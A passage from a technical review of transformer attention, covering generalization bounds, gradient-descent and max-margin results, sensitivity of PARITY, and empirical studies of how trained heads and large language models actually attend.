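Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, jointly bound the number and length of training strings for transformers with any number of layers. These transformers have no position encodings, and every number in the network takes one of a fixed, finite set of values. Later tokens cannot remove a key or value that an earlier token added to the context, so an automaton describing such a network never returns to a state it has left.

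To compare a trained model with the target, the proof builds an automaton that tracks whether the two have disagreed yet. If its longest chain of states has C steps, two models that agree on all strings of up to C letters agree on all strings. But training data contain only a sample of strings, and most strings of length C do not reach the end of the chain. With an alphabet of s letters, a random letter moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/s, so a string of K letters completes the chain with probability at least

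a = the chance of C or more successes in K trials with success rate 1/s

The number of strings that guarantees a given error on longer inputs is proportional to 1/a. The table shows this number for two letters and a chain of 10 steps, as a multiple of the number that would be enough if every string completed the chain.

| Length of strings | a | Strings | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
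| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 31 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40 |

Strings of 10 letters need 300 times as many tokens in total as strings of 20. Beyond about 30 letters, extra length is no longer worthwhile, and adding more independent strings helps more. Henry and colleagues also construct families of tasks and input distributions in which the expected error is of order 1/a divided by the number of strings, so the trade-off does not come from a loose proof. They saw the same pattern when they trained ordinary 32-bit transformers and tested them on strings five times as long.

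The theorem again assumes an idealised learner. One version returns any network that fits the data, and the number of strings it needs grows with the size of the network being trained. Another draws random weights until the network fits the data, which favours functions that many weight settings compute. A small construction lowers the bound on the number of strings this second learner needs. If a network of width 1,000 learns a function that a network of width 50 can compute, and both have four layers, the leading term in the bound falls from 4 million to 410,000. In the experiments, the size of the trained network hardly mattered, but targets that needed larger constructions required more and longer strings.

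The bounds give growth rates but no usable numbers. One of the two formulas for C contains the number of representable values raised to the power of the head dimension plus one, which is already 5 × 10²¹ for 8-bit numbers and a head dimension of 8. Fixed precision also rules out majority votes over long inputs, although it allows induction heads. Henry and colleagues accept this restriction because Yang, Bergsträßer and others proved in 2026 that, for the counting language of *Counting Like Transformers*, which can express majority, the required training length grows faster with program size than any computable function.

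### Gradient descent raises the score multiplier

A few theorems are about gradient descent itself, but for much simpler models. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* studies the task of averaging the data at q listed positions, where each input has its own list. The model has one layer and one head, with a single trainable matrix in place of QᵀK and a trainable V. All weights start at zero. The data vectors are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the list is random. Each training step uses the exact gradient of the average loss over all possible inputs, as if data were unlimited.

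With one-hot position vectors, the symmetry of the task keeps the weights in a simple form throughout training. V is always a multiple α of the matrix that copies the data. The merged matrix compares positions with the list and multiplies the result by a number C, apart from a constant that the softmax ignores. Training therefore moves only two numbers. C is the score multiplier, and each listed position gets a weight of

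1 / (q + (n − q)e^(−C))

The proof shows that α quickly settles near 1 and that C keeps rising. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss falls below any E > 0 within on the order of n²d/(ηE) steps, where η is the step size. Late in training, each step increases C by an amount proportional to e^(−2C), so C grows as half the logarithm of the number of steps. Reducing the leakage tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many steps.

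If the position vectors instead have random signs and are redrawn at every training step, training converges to a solution equivalent to the random polytope of Sanford and colleagues. In this case the theorem also covers longer inputs, although doubling the length can quadruple the loss. In the paper's simulations, a model trained this way on inputs of 200 tokens kept its accuracy on inputs of up to 400, while a model with fixed position vectors did not.

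This is much stronger than an existence proof, but the input already contains a suitable query vector for the listed positions. In the construction by Sanford and colleagues, a feed-forward network has to supply that vector. Here, gradient descent only has to make the head compare it with the position vectors, with the right strength.

### Growing towards the widest margin

The unlimited growth of C is an instance of a more general tendency. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model that classifies a sequence with one attention head and one trainable query vector p. The keys can be arbitrary, but the value weights are fixed, so each token moves the output towards or away from the correct label by a fixed amount. In each input, one token moves the output furthest towards the correct label. Since the softmax always leaves some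 weight on the other tokens, a longer p can always reduce the loss further.

The direction of p matters more than its length. Consider the shortest vector that satisfies

p · (k_best − k_t) ≥ 1, for every other token t in every training input

This is the max-margin solution, familiar from support vector machines. It has the smallest norm that achieves a gap of 1, so its direction gives the widest gap for any given norm. A designer who wanted to separate these tokens with the smallest possible weights would choose the same direction.

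Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that if p minimises the loss among all vectors of norm at most R, its direction approaches the max-margin direction as R grows. Like the sample bounds, this result describes an ideal minimiser. Their results for gradient descent need stronger conditions. If all tokens except the best one are equally useful, the norm of p grows without limit from any starting point, and with a single training input its direction also converges to the max-margin one. They show that this convergence can fail with more than one input. In general, gradient descent may settle on a token that is only better than its neighbours and separate it from the rest by the widest margin, so a head can become very sharp and still select the wrong token.

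*Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) extends the analysis to a wider family of training algorithms. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves that, on a retrieval task with squared error, the norm of the attention weights grows and their direction aligns with the max-margin solution. The proof assumes that training already reaches a low loss and that no finite weights fit the data exactly. Under such conditions, the norm of a trained head depends partly on how long training lasted and may be far larger than the task requires.

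This tendency towards sharp attention can hinder averaging. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) shows that training scores and values jointly concentrates attention on few tokens, even when a more even distribution would represent the same function. This does not happen in sparse token selection because the data vectors are random and independent, so any uneven attention among the listed positions raises the loss.

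### Solutions in narrow valleys

For some functions, the constructed weights lie in a region that training has trouble reaching. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with average sensitivity, which is the number of input letters that would each flip the answer if changed, averaged over inputs. For strings of length n, this average is n for PARITY, of order √n for a majority vote, and 1 for reading the first letter.

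The first theorem shows that a transformer with layer normalisation needs either large weights or strong amplification by the normalisation to compute a sensitive function. For PARITY, the average squared amplification, multiplied by a term that grows exponentially with the norms of QᵀK beyond the first layer, must grow at least as fast as √n / log n. The two-layer PARITY construction relies on strong amplification, because its normalisation has to enlarge a signal of order 1/n².

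Amplification also makes the solution fragile. Suppose we add a random vector of small, fixed length to all the parameters except the position embeddings. Hahn and Rofin prove that as n grows, the mean squared change in a ±1 output is eventually at least

(average sensitivity) / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For PARITY this is close to 1, which is also the error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority and first-letter functions the bound tends to zero. In the PARITY construction, even a slight change in the weights can bury the tiny signal.

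Other ways of computing PARITY have a similar problem. A model could average the input bits to get k/n, the fraction of ones, and have the feed-forward layer compute the parity from it. The layer's output must then switch between −1 and 1 whenever the fraction changes by 1/n. For n = 1,000, an error of 0.0005 in the fraction can move the output from 1 or −1 to 0. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this observation. In its analysis, functions that depend on products of many inputs require larger norms and a more sharply curved feed-forward function, which makes the loss around the solution more curved.

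The theorem describes the loss surface, not the path training takes across it. It holds the size of the disturbance fixed as n grows, so at any particular length a small enough disturbance does no harm. It also assumes attention without a causal mask. Training can still reach a sharp minimum. In 2024, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on PARITY with 25 letters, and 39 runs succeeded. In those runs, the sharpness of the loss rose abruptly just as the error fell to zero. At lengths from 4 to 30, sharpness increased steadily with length for PARITY but barely changed for the less sensitive functions.

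Writing out intermediate results removes the obstacle. If the model outputs the parity of each prefix in turn, every step depends only on the previous parity and one new letter, so the sensitivity of a step stays constant as the input grows. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness with this method even for inputs of about 300 letters.

### Learning to work step by step

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can learn such a step-by-step method. Their inputs are chains of clauses such as x₁ = g₁(x₀) and x₂ = g₂(x₁), followed by the value of x₀. Each g is an action that changes one value into another. The model writes the values of x₁, x₂ and so on in turn. At every step, the attention head must find the clause that contains the current variable, and the feed-forward layer must apply that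 clause's action.

The model has one layer and no position encoding, and the symbols have perpendicular embeddings. Variables, actions and starting values are random, and no variable occurs twice in a chain. The feed-forward weights start at random values. The merged matrix QᵀK starts at zero, and Huang and colleagues keep most of it fixed there, so that the head can only compare variable names in the relevant places. The feed-forward layer first learns single steps, and the attention head then learns from chains of two steps. Gradient descent still has to learn which names match and how sharply to attend.

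When exactly one action turns any given value into any other, as with rotations of a dial, the trained model solves chains of up to order d^c steps, where d is the number of symbols and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Its attention to irrelevant clauses is at most of order d^(−c), which corresponds to a score multiplier of order log d. This attention limits the chain length because longer chains contain more irrelevant clauses. A head that gives 1% of its attention to irrelevant clauses gives them about 17% when there are twenty times as many with the same scores.

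When the actions are all the permutations of the values, the guarantee extends only to twice the training length. Huang and colleagues attribute this to distractors, which are clauses whose actions also give the right value. Attending to a distractor causes no error in training, so the loss can fall before attention is sharp. For n values, (n − 1)! permutations turn one given value into another, but only one rotation does. Both counts are 1/n of the available actions, so the explanation also relies on the theorem's assumption that n is smaller in the permutation case.

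Repeated rounds of training close the gap. In each round, the model solves chains twice as long as before, then trains its attention head on its own answers. After on the order of log d rounds, it can solve the longest chains that the number of variables allows. For permutations of five or more values, standard conjectures imply that no fixed-depth transformer could give the final value without writing out the steps.

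## What trained transformers are found to do

Researchers can check whether training finds a constructed head by training a small model on the construction's own task and inspecting its attention weights. Sanford and colleagues did this in 2023 for sparse averaging, with 20 positions and three entries on each list. Each position's input had 32 coordinates: four for its data, seven for a random unit vector marking the position, and 21 for its list, which held the vectors of the three listed positions instead of their numbers. The model was a single attention layer with a key dimension of 100, trained on 1,000 examples. After 40,000 steps, its attention matrix resembled the constructed one, with most of the weight on the listed positions.

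A fully connected network with 256 hidden units and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with a hidden state of 800 numbers both did badly on new examples. At this length, the known lower bounds require only 40 hidden units for the first and about 10 bits of memory for the second, so they don't explain the poor results. The experiment therefore shows a difference in what the architectures learn from 1,000 examples, in addition to the proved difference in what they can express.

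A similar attention matrix is still weak evidence that the layer learned the construction. In seven dimensions, the inner product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically around 0.4 in absolute value, so a query that adds the three listed vectors will often score an unlisted position above a listed one. The construction computes its queries in a way that avoids this error, but attention matrices from a few examples can't show whether the trained layer does anything similar.

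### Searching a graph

Zhu and colleagues compared a construction with a trained model in more detail. Their model uses a continuous chain of thought, meaning it feeds its output vector back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a word. The input lists the edges of a directed graph, a starting node and two candidate nodes. The model must decide which candidate is reachable from the starting node.

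In the construction, the first layer copies each edge's source and target to that edge's marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it already contains and adds that edge's target. After c steps, the thought is a scaled sum of the embeddings of all nodes within c steps of the start, so the model explores every branch at once.

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model of width 768, with eight heads per layer, on graphs whose solutions take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps as words solved about 75%, and one with 12 layers solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%. In one example they show, the edge marker's first-layer attention goes almost entirely to the edge's source and target, as the construction requires. The table gives the second layer's attention to an average edge of each kind,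 summed over the heads.

| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Source reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Source on the frontier of the search | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the best path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The construction treats all reachable edges alike, but the trained model increasingly concentrates attention on the best path. By step 4, an edge on that path gets nearly eight times as much attention as the average reachable edge. The average reachable edge gets 2.4 times as much as an unreachable one, down from 53 times at step 1.

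The training targets were nodes on the best path, which could explain the preference. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained another model with random frontier nodes as targets. It was just as accurate, and its thoughts favoured the best path in a similar way, so the targets don't fully explain the preference.

The thoughts also have larger inner products with the embeddings of reachable nodes than with those of other nodes. Several branches are therefore present in the vector at once, but this doesn't establish that later steps use them all. One test would be to subtract a node's embedding from a thought and check whether the model can no longer follow that branch.

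### Averaging nearby examples

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, study averaging with weights that depend on distance. The prompt contains n points with the value of an unknown function at each, followed by a new point whose value the model must predict. Kernel regression, a classical method, predicts this value by averaging the known ones with weights proportional to e^(−r²/h²), where r is each point's distance from the new point and h is a chosen width. Softmax attention computes this average exactly if the scores are −r²/h².

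The construction needs five layers because the model first has to compute the squared distances. The bound on its largest parameter grows as n² and as the eighth power of both 1/h and the number of coordinates. For 32 points on a unit sphere with h = 1, the bound is on the order of 7 million, even if the function values don't exceed 1.

They then trained transformers on 50,000 random functions on the sphere and compared the last layer's attention scores with the kernel for h = 1. Over 5,000 test prompts, the average correlation was 0.86 for prompts with 4 points, 0.75 for 8, 0.69 for 16 and 0.67 for 32. For 5 to 8% of the prompts with up to 16 points, the correlation was zero or negative.

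The experiment supports the conclusion that the trained head usually gives more weight to nearby points. The correlations don't show that the head uses a Gaussian kernel specifically, because any score that falls with distance correlates with that kernel. For example, if the points are spread evenly over the sphere, the inner product of two points has a correlation of 0.90 with the kernel.

Trained heads can also depend on the magnitude of the inputs in a way that kernel weights do not. *SSA* (2025) studies in-context learning on inputs unlike those in training, and reports that attention collapses onto a single token when that token's value is unusually large, whether or not the token is relevant. Constructions rule this out by assuming an input bound B and choosing weights for that bound, but a trained model has no such guarantee outside the range of its training data.

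### Sporadic errors on flip-flop strings

Although a two-layer construction exists for the flip-flop language, trained transformers rarely process it perfectly. In 2023, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* reported results for 10,625 transformers. The baseline model had six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. It trained on 160,000 strings of 256 instructions, of which about 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. On new strings of this kind, models of the baseline size made no errors in 26,508 reads. Some two-layer models did not converge.

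The errors appeared when the mixture of instructions changed. One test used sparse strings with 98% ignores, and another used dense strings with 10%. Each contained about 350,000 reads. Most models made occasional errors on at least one test, and the error rate varied widely between random starting points and even during a single training run. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

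The errors occur partly because long gaps between a write and a read are very rare in the training data. For a read late in a training string, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions is a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The baseline model's entire training included only about 70 such reads. In the sparse test strings, the chance is 37%. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked far better than any other change, and 6 of 25 models trained this way made no errors on the tests. But rare long gaps can't be the whole explanation, because errors also occurred on the dense strings, and the LSTM learned from the same kind of data.

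Other changes helped less. Randomly switching off half of the embedding coordinates during training, or adding a penalty for spread-out attention, reduced errors on sparse strings by a factor of ten or more, but no such change reliably eliminated them. The attention penalty also made the heads easier to interpret. In one six-layer model, a head put all its attention on the latest write, which is the ideal pattern. Other heads trained with the penalty concentrated their attention just as sharply but on the wrong write, often the first in the string, much as the max-margin theorems allow.

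A simpler experiment shows how a correct head can fail on longer inputs. The researchers trained a model with one layer and one head on strings of 500 tokens, half of which were writes. They tested it on a string with two writes near the start, followed by 800 tokens that change nothing. Positions soon after the second write attended to it correctly, but attention drifted at later positions, and the last positions attended to recent irrelevant tokens. This is probably because the positions affect the scores in the wrong way, unlike the construction's recency bonus.

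*TRA* (2025) also studies flip-flop strings and proposes a similar hypothesis. It attributes failures on longer inputs to a conflict between a token's content and its position, because standard attention combines both in a single score. The constructions balance the two with a multiplier of order n, but a trained model has to learn the balance from strings of limited length.

### Lookups in longer inputs

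A softmax lookup gets steadily worse as the number of items grows, whereas flip-flop errors are scattered. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to output the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had one of ten classes and a priority drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model used vectors of 128 coordinates and trained for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items. The table gives the accuracy averaged over ten training runs. In the last row, a formula sharpens the softmax when attention is spread out.

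| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adjusted softmax | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

With 16,384 items, accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attention weights have spread out towards a plain average, as they must when the scores stay within fixed limits.

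This task becomes harder as the set grows, because there are more competitors and they are closer to the winner. The two highest of n random priorities differ by 1/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. If a head's scores rise in proportion to priority, its multiplier would have to grow in proportion to n, not just log n, to keep the winner's share of attention constant.

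The accuracy figures also don't show whether an error comes from blurred attention or from a wrong ranking. Veličković and colleagues report that the largest item sometimes does not get the highest score. In those cases, sharpening the softmax can make the result worse, which is one reason they adjust it only moderately.

*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) repeated the task with 100 models and the same training lengths. Normalising the head's output vector raised accuracy on longer inputs, and the advantage grew with length. This suggests that some of the information survives when attention spreads out. The outputs for different inputs move closer together, so later layers receive smaller differences than in training, but normalisation can enlarge those differences again.

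Large language models show the same contraction. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) measured one coordinate of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.2-1B and found that it varied less from input to input as the inputs got longer. Veličković and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2B for the maximum of a list and found that the attention of heads in the first block spread out as the list grew. Neither measurement alone shows that the model gives worse answers, since a head that averages should spread its attention over more tokens when there are more to average.

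When attention is too diluted for a lookup to work, generating more text may not fix the problem. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that attending to generated "thinking" tokens cannot help much unless at least one of those tokens put a noticeable share of its own attention on the target. Otherwise the generated tokens contain little information about the target for later tokens to copy.

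### Right answers from other weights

A model that solves a task need not use the constructed algorithm, and its attention weights can be misleading. In some flip-flop models, *Exposing Attention Glitches* found more attention on a wrong token than on the correct write. The prediction was still correct because the value matrix had made the wrong token's contribution small. When each token's attention weight was multiplied by the length of its value vector, the correct write ranked highest. Sharp attention is easier to interpret in a one-layer, one-head model, because the output can't depend on a token whose weight is practically zero, whereas with more layers and heads, information from that token can reach the output through other positions or heads.

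In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) fixed all the attention and feed-forward weights of two-layer transformers at random values. They trained only the token and position embeddings at the input and the matrix that converts the final vectors into predictions. In one task, a lookup, the input contains up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then repeats one marker, and the model must output that marker's value. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs.

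| Task | Random inner layers, width 1,024 | Random inner layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by marker | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random models developed the attention pattern of an induction head, although the query and key matrices that produced it were never trained. In the first layer, each value attended to its marker, and in the second, the repeated marker attended to the matching value.

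This is possible because an attention score depends on the input vectors as well as the matrices. Training can produce embeddings that give the right scores under a random product QᵀK, and a wide model has many directions available for them. The sparse averaging construction also relies on carefully chosen vectors instead of special matrices. Comparing a trained QᵀK with a constructed one entry by entry would therefore miss the induction head in a random model. Detecting it requires applying the product to vectors that the model uses.

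Random inner layers work only for some tasks. When Zhong and Andreas trained models of width 128 to memorise arbitrary associations, the fully trained models stored 81% of them and those with only their embeddings trained stored 5%. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. Random models were also poor at imitating other transformers whose vectors had more than about 16 dimensions. Algorithmic tasks are easier for random models because small circuits that use few dimensions can solve these tasks.

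Full training doesn't always lead to the same algorithm either. Zhong and Andreas note that earlier work had found two algorithms, the "Clock" and the "Pizza", in networks trained on modular addition. Both arrange the numbers in circles, as do the embeddings of the random models, so a researcher could not identify a network's algorithm from the circles alone.

### Extracting a program

If attention patterns and raw weights are both ambiguous, a stronger test is to write down the algorithm a model seems to use and check whether it accounts for the model's behaviour. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method for this. The method translates a transformer into a RASP program, which is the reverse of what a compiler such as Tracr does.

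The method first rewrites the whole trained transformer as a program in a version of RASP. This program is faithful to the model but far too large to be a useful explanation. The method then changes parts of the computation and measures the effect (causal interventions) to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. In experiments with small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, it often recovered simple, readable programs from models that also worked on longer inputs than they were trained on.

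This is better evidence than a similar attention pattern because the extracted program has to reproduce the model's behaviour. It supports the idea that models which generalise to longer inputs have often learned something like a theorist's construction. But there are exceptions, and a program that is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour need not be the only one the model contains. A larger model might have several ways to reach the same answer. The results also may not extend to language models, which learn many tasks at once from ordinary text.

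### Scores in current language models

For language models, it is easier to measure whether the scores are large enough for the constructions. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a program file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in every head. In Gemma 2B, this range averaged 5.7 and varied from 2.3 to 14.8 across heads. In Gemma 7B, it averaged 5.8 and varied from 0.09 to 32.7. The table shows the range a single constructed head needs for inputs of the same length.

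| Task for one head, 4,000 tokens | Range of scores needed |
|---|---|
| Average one of ten equal segments, with B = 1 and ε = 0.01 | 7.5 |
| Give one labelled token 99% of the attention | 12.9 |
| Give the latest of many matches 99%, wherever they fall | about 18,400 |

An average Gemma head could give a single token at most about 7% of its attention at this length. It could average one of ten segments with about 3% leakage, which is more than the example allows but may be good enough in practice. The heads with the widest ranges could do a precise lookup. No head has close to the range needed to pick the latest match, so these models must split that task between heads or layers, or use a less exact solution.

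The largest scores in other models are much higher. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 26 to 28 heads with scores above 100. That is roughly the range needed to pick the latest match among 1,000 tokens, but these heads are instead attention sinks, which send most of their attention to a token such as the first one in the text.

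These scores come from biases, which are constant vectors that the model adds to its queries and keys. A query bias gives every query the same preferences among the keys, which suits a head that nearly always attends to the same token. To compare a trained head with a construction, researchers need the differences between scores, because a score can be high without being much higher than the others.

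Engineers often limit the scores, because very large ones can make training unstable. One method, QK-clip, shrinks a head's query and key matrices whenever its largest score exceeds a threshold. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) tests thresholds of 30 and 100, the values from the original work on the method. Both allow an ordinary lookup, since finding a labelled item among a million tokens requires a range of about 19. But if scores stay between −100 and 100, a single head can put 99% of its attention on the latest match only within about 43 positions.

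Another method, query-key normalisation, rescales each query and key to a fixed length. With a key dimension of d and the usual division by √d, no score can then exceed √d, unless learned scaling factors raise the limit. If all the other keys were perpendicular to the query, a perfect match among a million tokens would get only 7.6% of the attention for d = 128, where the limit is 11.3, and 0.3% for d = 64. A larger gap between the match's score and the others has to come from the learned factors or from keys that point away from the query.

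*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found effects in this direction in a set of language models that differed in a few design choices. The models with query-key normalisation spread their attention more widely and put less of it on the "needle", a fact placed in a long text for the model to find. But all the models showed little sign of specialised retrieval heads while generating answers, so the experiment does not show that normalisation weakened such heads.

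Scores also tend to grow more during training when the inputs are longer. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) trained language models with a head dimension of 64 on inputs of 512, about 2,000 and about 8,000 tokens, and found larger maximum scores on longer inputs. Increasing the head dimension reduced the growth. The constructions with segment labels have the same trade-off between dimension and multiplier. The large scores caused training to diverge mainly in bfloat16, and 32-bit training was much more stable.

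Direct measurements of the gap are rarer, because researchers first have to know which tokens a head should select. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) handles this by placing a passage containing the answer among distracting passages. It identifies the 1 to 2% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that are most responsible for retrieval, and measures how far the target's attention scores exceed the distractors'. The selection of heads is reliable, since the top 16 heads' scores on separate sets of examples have a correlation of 0.96. The gap shrinks when more of the distractors closely resemble the target. Multiplying the attention scores by 1.11, which should sharpen attention towards the target, consistently made the model's answers worse.
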